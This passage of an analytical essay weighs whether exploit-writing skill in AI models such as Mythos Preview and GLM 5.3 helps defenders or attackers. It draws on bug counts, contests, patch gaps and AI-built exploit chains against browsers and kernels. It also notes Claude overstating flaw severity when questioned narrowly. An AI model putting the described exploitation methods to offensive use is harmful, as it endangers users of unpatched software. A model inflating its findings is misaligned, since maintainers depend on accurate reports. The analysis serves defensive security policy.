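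Provos considers a proof of concept essential because reading code alone produces too many false alarms. Rating the severity of the eighteen-year-old flaw required further evidence, so he used Opus 4.7 to show that an attacker could read and write memory, which supported a high rating. Confirming that the flaw was critical would have required a working exploit, which the model declined to finish. A model could therefore find and prove the flaw without exploit development, but its exact severity remained undetermined.

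The security company AISLE tested eight models on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Mythos Preview had found and exploited. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight recognised the flaw, including the smallest, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. But AISLE had given the models the relevant code, which removes most of the search, and a model that flags all code as flawed would also pass. AISLE's *System Over Model* partly answers these objections with a simple scanner that goes through a whole codebase, and FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed new bugs that it found. AISLE sells a system for finding and fixing flaws, so it benefits if people believe that the system matters more than the model.

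People rarely write about scanning a project for a month and finding nothing, so the published searches are mostly successes. Mozilla is a partial exception, since it says that its early experiments with GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.5, in which the models only read the code, raised too many false alarms to be practical. A few confirmed counterexamples are still enough to refute the claim that a model must be good at exploits to find serious flaws, but this bias makes it hard to estimate how often such searches work. None of the reports has a control group, meaning a second search of the same code, on the same budget, with a model that differs only in its exploit skill, so nobody can tell how many flaws the weaker model missed for lack of that skill.

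### A contest with planted flaws

The organisers of a contest can at least count the flaws that competitors miss, because they know what there is to find. DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Each team's system had to find and patch flaws without human help for about 143 hours, using $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The organisers had written most of the flaws for the contest, modelling them on earlier ones, and planted them in real open-source software.

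DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, and patched 43. DARPA calls this 68% of the flaws identified, but 43 is 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those the systems found. (Older accounts give lower percentages because DARPA first gave the total as 70.) In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 37% and patched 25%. A flaw counted if any of the seven systems found it, so a defender with only one of them should expect less.

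The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, six in C programs and 12 in Java programs. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that the systems patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C ones. Six is a small sample, but the planted flaws may have made patching C code look easier than it is.

No team had to write a working exploit. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK* that a system proved a flaw by submitting an input that made the program behave abnormally, for example by crashing. This proof earned one or two points, depending on speed, and a working patch earned three to six. In the semifinal, a team could submit a patch only for a flaw it had proved itself, which penalised systems that were good at repair but poor at discovery. The final dropped this rule and tested every patch against all teams' triggering inputs. Three of the 11 patches for real Java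 flaws came from systems that had produced no triggering input. DARPA's previous contest of this kind, which ended in 2016, did involve writing exploits against opponents.

The contest is good evidence that automated systems can find and patch many flaws with nothing beyond a proof of concept. It is weaker evidence about language models, which did only part of the work. Two of the seven teams relied on fuzzing to find flaws and used models in supporting roles. Trail of Bits, which came second, avoided the most advanced reasoning models because it believed that cheaper ones would be good enough if it divided the problem well. The teams spent roughly $359,000 in the final, including about $82,000 on language models.

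### What changed with Mythos Preview

Mozilla later searched Firefox with Mythos Preview, which is good at writing exploits. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 flaws that an early version of the model had found, according to the announcement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Mozilla rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. The total is about twelve times the 22 that Opus 4.6 found, and the number of high-severity flaws rose by about the same factor.

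But the search method had changed along with the model. Anthropic's researchers ran the January search in two weeks. By April, Mozilla had built its own harness on top of its fuzzing system. The harness ran many copies of a model in separate virtual machines and gave each a file to search. Mozilla had also connected it to the rest of its work on security bugs, from removing duplicates to shipping fixes. It developed all this with Opus 4.6, which had already found what the company calls an impressive number of unknown flaws. Mozilla credits the improvement to both more capable models and better techniques for using them, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

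Other models were still contributing in April. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Besides the 271, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla found another 111 itself. Roughly a third of those 111, or about 37, came from the same pipeline running other models. Mozilla has not said how many searches each model ran, so it's impossible to tell from these counts which model found more for the same effort.

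In Anthropic's larger OSS-Fuzz test, Mythos Preview produced about twice as many crashes as Opus 4.6. If the same ratio held for Firefox, the better model would account for a factor of two of the increase, and the pipeline and extra searching would account for the remaining factor of six. This is a rough estimate, and the model's share could well be larger, because Firefox is harder than much of the software in that test and Opus 4.6 had already found some of the easier flaws.

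Even the model's contribution need not come from exploit skill. Mozilla says each new model gets better at finding possible bugs, writing test cases and explaining the consequences, all at the same time, which sounds like general improvement. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes the company as saying it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. The later near-tie between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 at triggering crashes also suggests that exploit skill need not be the source.

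Exploit skill would be most likely to help with sandbox escapes, flaws that let an attacker out of the restricted process in which Firefox runs a web page. In a real attack, someone would first have to take over that process with a different flaw. The model can skip this step because Mozilla lets it modify Firefox's code so that the restricted process behaves as if an attacker already controlled it. The model then has to demonstrate only the escape. Still, some of the 12 bug reports that Mozilla made public go further than a crash. One describes reliably exploiting a race condition, and two describe primitives that an attacker could build on. Exploit skill may have helped to produce these demonstrations, but it probably explains only a small part of the 271 flaws, since a suitable crash is enough for Mozilla to rate a flaw as high.

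Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partner organisations access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, raised the totals much further. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. One partner, Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Separately, Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 suspected flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of these. They found that 90.6% were real and agreed that 62.4% were high or critical.

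Searching on this scale would have produced large numbers with a weaker model too. Anthropic says that many generally available models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security), security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models and complains that Anthropic withholds the details needed to check. Anthropic says it withholds them because most of the flaws are still unpatched. That justifies withholding details of individual flaws, but it doesn't explain why the company hasn't published a comparison of models on equal budgets.

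### From reports to patches

At the time of that first update, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low count. Many reports were still early in the 90 days that finders usually allow before publishing a flaw. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably missing patches. Maintainers also had too much to do, and some asked Anthropic to slow down, although they took only two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw.

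Anthropic's later headline figures cover flaws of every severity, so they should be compared with the all-severity figures that Openwall (2026) copied from the company's public dashboard in May, which showed 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched, or 6%. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, or 12%. The patched share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of these may not need one, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check and warns that they may include false positives.

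The queue before that stage is even longer. By November, Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, had produced 37,966 suspected flaws. Security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers by this route. Anthropic identifies human review as the limiting step, so a model that found twice as many flaws would mostly lengthen the queue.

An outside check suggests that even these counts are too high. About five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's dashboard with its ledger of findings. The dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger marked only 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Maintainers had patched 18 of the published findings before Anthropic reported them. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received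 five reports and confirmed one vulnerability. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but anyone can repeat his count.

Garrity also found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%. The security firms that Anthropic engaged agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 88% of the cases they reviewed. Anthropic explains that maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude lacks. Skill at attacking code would not supply those rules. The Mythos models probably produced most of these findings, and if so, their strong ability to write exploits did not prevent the disagreement.

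Patching went much faster where the people receiving the reports owned the code. Anthropic's business customers used Opus 4.7, another model that was poor at exploits, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks after Anthropic offered them Claude Security. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own software, whereas open-source fixes usually have to wait for a volunteer.

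## Defensive tasks that use a working exploit

If human review limits how fast defenders fix flaws, a working exploit helps when it saves reviewers time or changes a decision. How often that happens depends on the task.

### Confirming that a flaw is real

A working exploit adds little when confirming a memory flaw, since AddressSanitizer and a crashing input are usually enough. But a crash in a test program may not show whether an attacker could reach the faulty code in the real product. CrowdStrike's *Beyond the Model* describes the security company's trials of several models, including Mythos Preview, on open-source software. At first the models produced thousands of suspected flaws. Most were theoretical, unreachable or impossible to reproduce, and the false-positive rate was close to 80%. CrowdStrike then added threat modelling, which limits the search to code an attacker can reach;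 a validation step; and exploit verification, which tries to reproduce and combine the flaws in a realistic environment. The false-positive rate fell to about 20%, which reduces the reports a reviewer must read for each real flaw from about five to between one and two.

CrowdStrike, which sells security software, doesn't report how much each step contributed. Threat modelling alone should have removed many of the unreachable findings. Only about half of the confirmed findings came with a working proof-of-concept exploit, so the company evidently confirmed the rest without one.

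Logic flaws are harder to confirm than memory errors because tools like AddressSanitizer do not detect them, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot validate them as reliably. Roughly a quarter of the public vulnerability records that Anthropic listed on its dashboard in November concern problems other than memory errors, such as login bypasses and forged certificates. The most convincing proof of a logic flaw is a working exploit that does what the software should prevent, such as logging in without a password. Writing one usually takes little skill in exploit development, though. CSET notes that an exploit for a simple web flaw often takes only a few lines of code and resembles exploits for similar flaws, whereas a memory exploit may require careful control of how the program arranges its data. Exploits are therefore most useful for confirming the flaws that are easiest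 to exploit. Opus 4.8's part in the Zcash exploit suggests that a model can help with exploits for logic flaws while remaining poor at browser exploits.

A demonstration can also mislead by assuming the flaw it is supposed to prove. *Can you just vibe vulnerabilities* describes a weekend of experiments in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, tested its own finding this way. Even an exploit that really works can succeed without using the reported flaw. Cheng and colleagues report that in two-hour attempts at ExploitGym, Mythos Preview captured the secret flag on 226 tasks but used the intended flaw on only 157 of them, getting in some other way on the remaining 69 (31%). Another way in is useful for a defender to know about, but it doesn't confirm the original report.

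Companies that run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, now receive many long and plausible reports written by AI. Chauvin sees a shift across the industry towards requiring a proof of concept instead, and cites Google's April 2026 changes to the Android and Chrome bounties as an example. According to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, Google raised rewards for Android, lowered payouts for Chrome and aimed to reward quality over quantity. Requiring a demonstration moves much of the work of checking from the company to the person reporting the flaw. An input that causes a crash demonstrates a memory flaw almost as well as a full exploit does, so the new rules are better evidence that demonstrations are valuable than that exploit skill is.

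Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed* advertises that Google's own security agent, CodeMender, builds an exploit and runs it in an environment the customer manages, to prove that a flaw is exploitable and eliminate false positives. In July 2026 Google announced a specialised model for CodeMender and restricted the model to governments and trusted partners. Popa and Flynn (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, explain that Google fine-tuned a small general-purpose model to find, validate and patch flaws. In a test on the V8 JavaScript engine with a fixed number of runs, the fine-tuned model found 55 confirmed issues, compared with 47 for the original model and 36 for Opus 4.6.

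Google tuned Flash Cyber for defensive work, but the model can also write exploits. During a two-hour search of Google's cloud systems, it found a memory flaw in a sensitive service and wrote an exploit that worked every time. The exploit got past two standard defences, one that places code at random addresses and one that stops a program from running code in memory it can also write to. Popa and Flynn do not say whether the fine-tuning rewarded writing exploits or whether the original model could already write them.

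### Rating severity

A bug's severity is easier to misjudge than its existence. A researcher at the security company Calif asked Claude how an attacker might have broken into a system. Claude listed five plausible bugs, all of which needed unusual settings or the user's explicit approval to exploit. When the researcher asked a narrower question, Claude reported seven "confirmed exploitable" routes, three of them supposedly critical. The researcher was sceptical and asked for a proof of concept.

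Crash reports can also understate how serious a flaw is. In November 2024 a fuzzer reported a flaw in the Linux kernel as an out-of-bounds read, because its checker flags the first bad access. The code then wrote to the same wrong place, and a write is much more useful to an attacker. Mythos Preview later turned this flaw into an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. An engineer could have corrected the rating by reading the rest of the function and noticing the write.

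Reading the source code was less reliable for the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw that AISLE later showed to eight models. The flaw is in a file-sharing server, and Mythos Preview's exploit gave anyone who could reach the server over the internet complete control of the machine. Carlini and colleagues write that they might have judged the flaw unexploitable from the code, because compilers usually place a guard value beside this kind of buffer, and the program stops if something overwrites that value. But FreeBSD's compiler setting adds the guard only to functions that contain arrays of characters, and this buffer was an array of integers. They noticed the missing guard only because the model tried to write an exploit.

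This is the best documented case of an exploit attempt changing a judgement of severity. An engineer could have found the missing guard by inspecting the compiled function, which is far easier than writing the exploit, but would have needed a reason to look. CSET explains that defences like this take effect when a program runs and do not appear in the vulnerable code, so a model may have to study build scripts and watch the program run. Anthropic lists the flaw's severity as high rather than critical, even though the exploit was complete.

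For some flaws, a proof of concept that crashes the machine is already a working exploit, because the crash itself is the harm. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that lets an attacker crash a machine over a network, and repeated crashes could keep a service offline. Skill in exploit development would add nothing in such a case unless someone suspects that the flaw allows a worse attack.

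Rating flaws one at a time can also fail because attackers combine them. Cloudflare, one of the Glasswing partners, ran Mythos Preview on more than 50 of its repositories. The model combined low-severity flaws into more serious attacks, according to *Anthropic model can chain bugs into exploits, Cloudflare* (Tarre, 2026). VPNCentral's *Cloudflare says Anthropic’s Mythos Preview can build working exploit chains* reports that earlier models could often spot a possible flaw and explain why it looked dangerous, but often could not prove that an attacker could reach it. A team that postpones all low-severity reports would miss such combinations even if it rated every flaw correctly.

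In contrast to these cases, Mythos Preview's severity ratings exactly matched those of expert reviewers for 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed, and were within one level for 98%. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objects that Anthropic used this small sample to support a claim of thousands of severe flaws. The way the sample was selected is a bigger problem than its size. A random sample of 198 would estimate the agreement rate to within about five percentage points, but Anthropic sent its reviewers the flaws that the model considered most severe. Agreement is easier when most reports belong in the top categories.

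In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier calls the figure impressive but incomplete, because Anthropic did not say how often the model flagged sound code. Anthropic has since partly filled that gap by reporting that outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they had reviewed by November. That rate excludes findings the models filtered out before the firms saw them.

Some of the model's ratings probably relied on exploits. Reports from its searches included a proof of concept, and in the FreeBSD search the researchers asked for exploits so that they could submit the most severe flaws. But Carlini and colleagues do not say how many of the 198 flaws the model had tried to exploit, or how well it rated flaws from reading alone.

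Anthropic says the outside firms reproduce each flaw and then judge its severity, but does not mention them writing full exploits. If they generally didn't, experts who had only reproduced the flaws gave the same rating as an exploit-capable model nearly nine times in ten, and exploit skill would have changed the rating in at most about one report in nine. However, the reviewers may have seen the model's exploit evidence, which could partly explain their agreement. Asking them to rate some reports with that evidence removed would settle this with little extra work.

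### Choosing what to patch first

Installing patches is a larger problem than rating a single flaw. According to Chauvin, about 48,000 flaws were published in 2025, 4,000 of them critical, and the American government added 240 flaws to its list of those that have been exploited. By late June 2026, the year's count had already reached nearly two-thirds of the 2025 total, according to CrowdStrike, a pace that would bring the whole year to around 65,000.

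One in twelve flaws is rated critical, and only a small share of those are on the government's list of flaws known to have been used in attacks. Fixing the listed flaws first is sensible and doesn't require AI. But a flaw is added to the list only after someone notices an attack, and exploit tests could identify dangerous flaws earlier.

An experiment by Carlini and colleagues gives some idea of how much such tests could narrow the queue. They gave Mythos Preview 100 published memory flaws in the Linux kernel and asked which looked exploitable. The model chose 40, then tried to write an exploit for each, sometimes using other flaws as well. More than half of the attempts succeeded. Trying to exploit the flaws therefore cut the list from the 40 the model had picked by reading to a little over 20.

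Suppose the same proportions held for 4,000 critical flaws, and one organisation had to fix them all at a hypothetical rate of 400 a month. The work would take ten months, and in random order a flaw would wait five months on average. If the organisation first fixed the 1,600 that looked exploitable to a reader, those would take four months, with an average wait of two. If exploit tests cut that group to 800, the average wait would fall to one month. Reading accounts for three of the four months saved, although the model that did the reading was also very good at developing exploits, which may have helped it choose.

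Attackers can run the same tests. If they now use 240 of these flaws but could write exploits for all 800, they would have more than three times as many to choose from. The table shows the resulting exposure, the number of flaws attackers use times the average number of months each stays open. It assumes that all 240 are among the 800 and that attackers start at once.

| How the defender orders the queue | Attackers use 240 flaws | Attackers use 800 flaws |
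|---|---|---|
| At random | 1,200 | 4,000 |
| By reading the code | 480 | 1,600 |
| By exploit tests | 240 | 800 |

Exploit tests halve the exposure compared with reading, whatever attackers do. But if giving defenders the tests also gives the same skill to attackers who would otherwise lack it, exposure rises from 480 to 800. If attackers would have gained the skill anyway, the tests cut exposure from 1,600 to 800. As in the formula for usable attacks, whether the tests help overall depends on how likely attackers are to gain the skill anyway. The break-even probability here is a little under 30%.

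The example does not account for mistakes. Nobody tried to exploit the 60 kernel flaws that the model set aside, so some of them may be dangerous. A failed exploit attempt is also a poor reason to send a flaw to the back of the queue, where it might wait nearly ten months. It is safer to fix the proven flaws first, then those that looked exploitable but where the attempt failed, and then the rest. Whether a flaw matters to a particular company also depends on its settings and on which machines an outsider can reach. Running the exploit in the customer's environment, as CodeMender does, takes these details into account, which a general severity score cannot do.

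### Checking that a patch holds

CSET considers exploitation useful to defenders mainly for testing whether a patch properly fixes a flaw. It thinks this may become especially important as models write more patches, because those patches will need automated verification.

The basic test of a patch is to rerun the original exploit on the patched version. If the exploit still works, the patch has failed. If it doesn't, the engineer may have blocked only that exploit and left the underlying flaw in place. An input that crashes the program can serve for the same test, and for a memory flaw it is usually much easier to produce than a working exploit.

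Trying several routes makes the test stricter, and Heldt and colleagues found that other exploits sometimes still worked. To find these routes, the tester has to understand the root cause well enough to reach the same mistake with different inputs, and writing a good patch requires the same understanding. For memory flaws, then, a model trained only to find and repair flaws could generate many of the tests itself, each ending in a crash. Taking full control of the program would add little evidence that the mistake is still there. Logic flaws often cause no crash, so the natural test is to repeat the forbidden action.

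No number of failed attacks can show that a patch is complete. CSET relates this to the mathematical result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether some path through it leads to an exploitable state. A failed attack is stronger evidence that a patch works when the tester is skilled, so a defender who checks patches with a weak model may trust patches that a better attacker can get around.

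### Testing defences against whole attacks

Exploit skill is hardest to replace when testing mitigations, the built-in defences meant to stop an attacker who has already found a flaw. A crash is almost no help because it shows that the flaw exists but does not test the defences.

Carlini and colleagues distinguish mitigations that create a hard barrier from those that mostly make an attack tedious. Tedium does not deter a model, so the second kind may become much weaker. Cheng and colleagues' results on V8 show why the tester's skill matters. Every model they tested could trigger the known flaws, but only Mythos Preview reliably escaped the sandbox that V8 puts around a web page's data. It did so in over half of the 41 cases. Testing with any of the other models would have made the sandbox seem much stronger than it was. For one flaw, Mythos Preview built an exploit that worked nearly every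 time, while the publicly known ones worked only some of the time. Seunghyun Lee, one of the makers of ExploitBench, had discussed the same approach with another expert, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

Evidence from failed attacks can go out of date quickly. In April 2026, Mythos Preview could not exploit any of the remotely triggerable flaws it had found in the Linux kernel. Carlini and colleagues attributed this to the kernel's layered defences. In October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described a remote attack on Linux by an unreleased research model. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026), the exploit let an attacker with no account run commands with full administrator rights on servers that accept multipath TCP, a way of sending one connection over several network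 routes. The two models may have attacked different flaws, but the October attack showed that the kernel's defences were not sufficient, despite the April result.

The same account covers four other attacks. In Chrome, the model combined four flaws so that a web page could run a program on an ordinary Mac. It corrupted the JavaScript engine's memory, escaped the engine's sandbox, used a timing flaw to learn the memory layout of the more privileged browser process, and then took over that process. In Safari, a web page could read a visitor's history and cookies and act on other sites where the visitor was logged in. One of the remaining attacks extracted photos from a stolen, locked Android phone, and the other crashed Windows servers remotely.

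This work led to fixes for defenders. Kumari reports in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* that Google patched 62 Chrome flaws that Anthropic had reported, including 13 sandbox escapes and 21 that could compromise the process that draws web pages. Apple and Microsoft also issued fixes. Linux kernel developers have fixed the Linux flaw, but Mynavi News notes that distributors differ in how far they have passed the fix on. It also reports that The Hacker News could not confirm the Android fix from public records.

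Whole exploit chains provide information that the separate flaws do not. A flaw that only reveals how memory is arranged may look minor until it turns out to be the missing step in an attack on Chrome, and the browser's developers can see from the chain which defences failed and in what order. But the published chain used only four flaws, and Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* reports that all 62 were rated high or critical. Most of the flaws were therefore rated serious and fixed without appearing in that chain, although the model may have built other exploits for some of them.

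Anthropic concludes that defenders need powerful models too. According to Mynavi News, the company argues that anyone can now develop exploits like these without human intervention, and it recommends that security professionals apply for its verification programme, which includes access to Mythos 5.1. The demonstration doesn't show that anyone can do this, because it used a model that the public cannot obtain. Root.cz notes that Anthropic published the results itself and that nobody has documented an independent replication. The recommendation is more persuasive for the makers of browsers and operating systems, who design the mitigations and need to know whether those mitigations work. Most other defenders rely on this small group's results and don't have to repeat the attacks.

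### Penetration tests and detection rules

In a penetration test, a written analysis can list an organisation's weaknesses, but only a successful break-in proves that an attacker can combine them to get in and shows whether anybody notices. Often the tester needs only a short web exploit, or can rely on reused passwords and careless settings, which Opus 5 handled about as well as Mythos 5.

New exploits matter when the client has no such easy weaknesses. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview took hours to write exploits that expert penetration testers said would have taken them weeks. That speed would make thorough tests affordable for more organisations, and it would save an intruder with the model just as much time.

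Defenders can write and test some detection rules, which look for signs of an attack in network traffic or system records, without a working exploit. For the FreeBSD flaw, a defender could write two kinds of rule. One would flag any request in which the login data is longer than the space the server sets aside for it. Writing this rule requires understanding the flaw, and a crashing input is enough to test it. It would catch any exploit that uses the flaw, provided the defender can read the traffic. The other kind would look for what an attacker does after getting in. Mythos Preview's exploit added a new login key to the administrator's account, and running the exploit on a test machine would show which records this leaves. But another attacker might do something else after getting in, so a rule based on this exploit could miss other attacks.

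A working exploit helps detection most when the flaw leaves no visible trace, for instance because traffic is encrypted, and the defender has to recognise the consequences. There seems to be little public evidence on how much it improves detection. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, which pairs lessons in attack and defence, comes closest to providing it, but did not compare detection rules written with and without a working exploit.

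## How far attackers are held back when a model lacks exploit skill

In the worked examples, the case for exploit training depended on how likely attackers are to get the skill anyway. Supporters often treat this as certain, because a developer who leaves out the training cannot control what other developers release. If they are right, one developer's restraint achieves little. By November 2026, laboratory trials had shown what an attacker could do with particular models, and investigations of real intrusions what some attackers were doing.

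### What exploit skill adds to a published patch

Once a patch is public, most of an attacker's remaining work is exploit development. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's models on 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. Each model received the code change, Mozilla's severity rating and two builds of the engine, from before and after the fix. The model had to write an input that crashed only the older build. Mythos Preview did this for 14 patches and Opus 4.8 for 11.

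The models then had to turn their crashes into exploits that read a secret file. Mythos Preview succeeded with eight flaws, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 succeeded with two. The gap was wider on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, for which the models had compiled programs but no source code. Opus 4.8 could crash the machine with 15 of them and Mythos Preview with 18, but only Mythos Preview gained full control. It did so with each of eight flaws, at an average cost of about $2,000 per flaw. Opus 4.8 built several of the primitives it needed but could not chain them.

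Weak exploit skill therefore held a model back even when someone had shown it the flaw. The conditions were easier than in a real attack, though, because the Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox and the Windows flaws are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the machine.

An attacker also needs only one working exploit per release. Fifteen of the Firefox patches shipped in the same version. Opus 4.8 exploited two of 18 patches. At that rate, if success on each patch is independent, it would have an 83% chance of exploiting at least one of the 15, and Mythos Preview would be almost certain to. In a batch of three, the chances would be about 30% for Opus 4.8 and 83% for Mythos Preview. So a large difference in exploit skill can make little difference to whether an attacker gets through, especially when a release contains many fixes.

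### An open-weight model against Firefox

Z.ai released GLM 5.3 in August 2026. Unlike Mythos Preview, it is an open-weight model, so anyone can run it without its safeguards. Ament, Edelman and Barry tested it on Firefox with their colleagues at Epoch AI and describe the results in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026).

Mozilla puts security fixes into Firefox's public source code, described as ordinary improvements, before it ships them to users. This delay is called the patch gap. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, reports that the researchers gave GLM 5.3 a Firefox release, a few simple tools and public information, and told it to look for fixes that the release did not yet contain. Without further help, the model had to recognise the security fixes among the other changes, choose which flaws to use and build a complete attack.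 To succeed, it had to produce a web page that read a file from the visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded.

GLM 5.3 successfully exploited all six Firefox releases that were current between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing each. The Russian news report *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) gives the development time as 12 to 48 hours. An attacker could have used a web page containing such an exploit to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep someone logged in.

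The six successes are not fully independent because, according to the same report, every attack escaped the sandbox through the same unpublished flaw, which the model rediscovered each time. The published fixes therefore supplied only part of each attack. Mozilla closed the sandbox flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after the researchers reported it, so an attacker would now need another way out. The researchers also spent about $100,000 trying to do the same to Chrome and failed, though they warn that a better model might succeed. They tested only whether the model could build the attack, and a criminal would also have to bring victims to the page.

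Still, the result is bad news for anyone who publishes fixes before shipping them, because bland descriptions did not hide the security fixes from the model. The researchers advise software makers to shorten the patch gap and to avoid fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could chain them. Mozilla had already moved from monthly to roughly weekly minor updates, and the six releases covered 40 days, a little under a week each. If the necessary fixes were public on the day of each release, an attacker who needed two days would still have had almost five days before the next version.

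Keeping a fix secret may not be enough to stop attackers. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an open-source developer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of it, before the patch was public.

### How long the skill stays scarce

In July 2026, AISI concluded in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It gave two Chinese models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM 5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older. On the simulated company network "The Last Ones", GLM 5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier.

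AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from only a few ranges. V4-Pro did worse there than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier, so it was probably more than seven months behind the frontier. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also warned that the estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump in skill that came with Mythos Preview.

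GLM 5.3 repeated at least part of that jump. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM 5.3 completed 50 exploits in 410 attempts when Anthropic tested it on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Z.ai took about four months to come that close. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights private, so it has an interest in portraying open-weight models as dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which uses an index of cyber skill, gives a longer lag of 6–7 months for GLM 5.3.

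Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM 5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by having it practise security tasks in controlled environments. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that the company used the same base model as GLM 5.2 and expanded only the later training. By Z.ai's own figures, the score for triggering known flaws on CyberGym rose from 77.2% to 84.5%. On ExploitGym, with a two-hour budget, the number of completed tasks rose from 29 to 105.

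Training meant to improve discovery came with a much larger gain in exploitation. Some of the practice tasks may have rewarded exploits, or exploit skill may have come with better discovery and coding. GLM 5.3's score on one software engineering test also rose from 46.2 to 66.9, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of security practice. But they show that a company with a good base model can add a lot of exploit skill within a few months.

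Other companies may not choose to train their models in exploit development. Xiaomi rewarded its model for causing a crash but for nothing beyond that, and Kimi never achieved code execution in Brumley's tests. So in autumn 2026, attackers' access to this level of skill without safeguards depended heavily on Z.ai's decision. If Z.ai had held back from this training, it would have made more difference to attackers than if a company that keeps its models' weights private had done so.

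If a leading developer trains its models without exploit skill, this might also slow its followers, because developers who train on those models' outputs could not copy the skill from them. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry suggest that Z.ai may have trained GLM 5.2 on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. This is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

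### What a few months are worth

How much a delay helps depends on how an attacker's development time compares with the patch gap. In Xiao and colleagues' sample, the median time from public fix to Firefox release was 19 days. For Windows, they used Microsoft's Autopatch service as a relatively fast example. Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of a company's devices and forces a restart on day 11. The table shows how long an attacker with a finished exploit could use it before the fix arrived.

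| Time needed to write the exploit | Firefox fix that ships after 19 days | Windows device that restarts on day 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 18.5 days | 10.5 days |
| 2 days | 17 days | 9 days |
| 2 weeks | 5 days | None |
| 1 month | None | None |

The public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a well-known flaw in corporate networking equipment, took about two weeks to appear in 2023. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. At that speed, anyone who updated promptly was fairly safe. An attacker who needs two days is almost as dangerous as one who needs 12 hours, so leaving out exploit training helps very little if it only makes a model slower at writing exploits. It helps much more while it keeps attackers dependent on scarce human experts.

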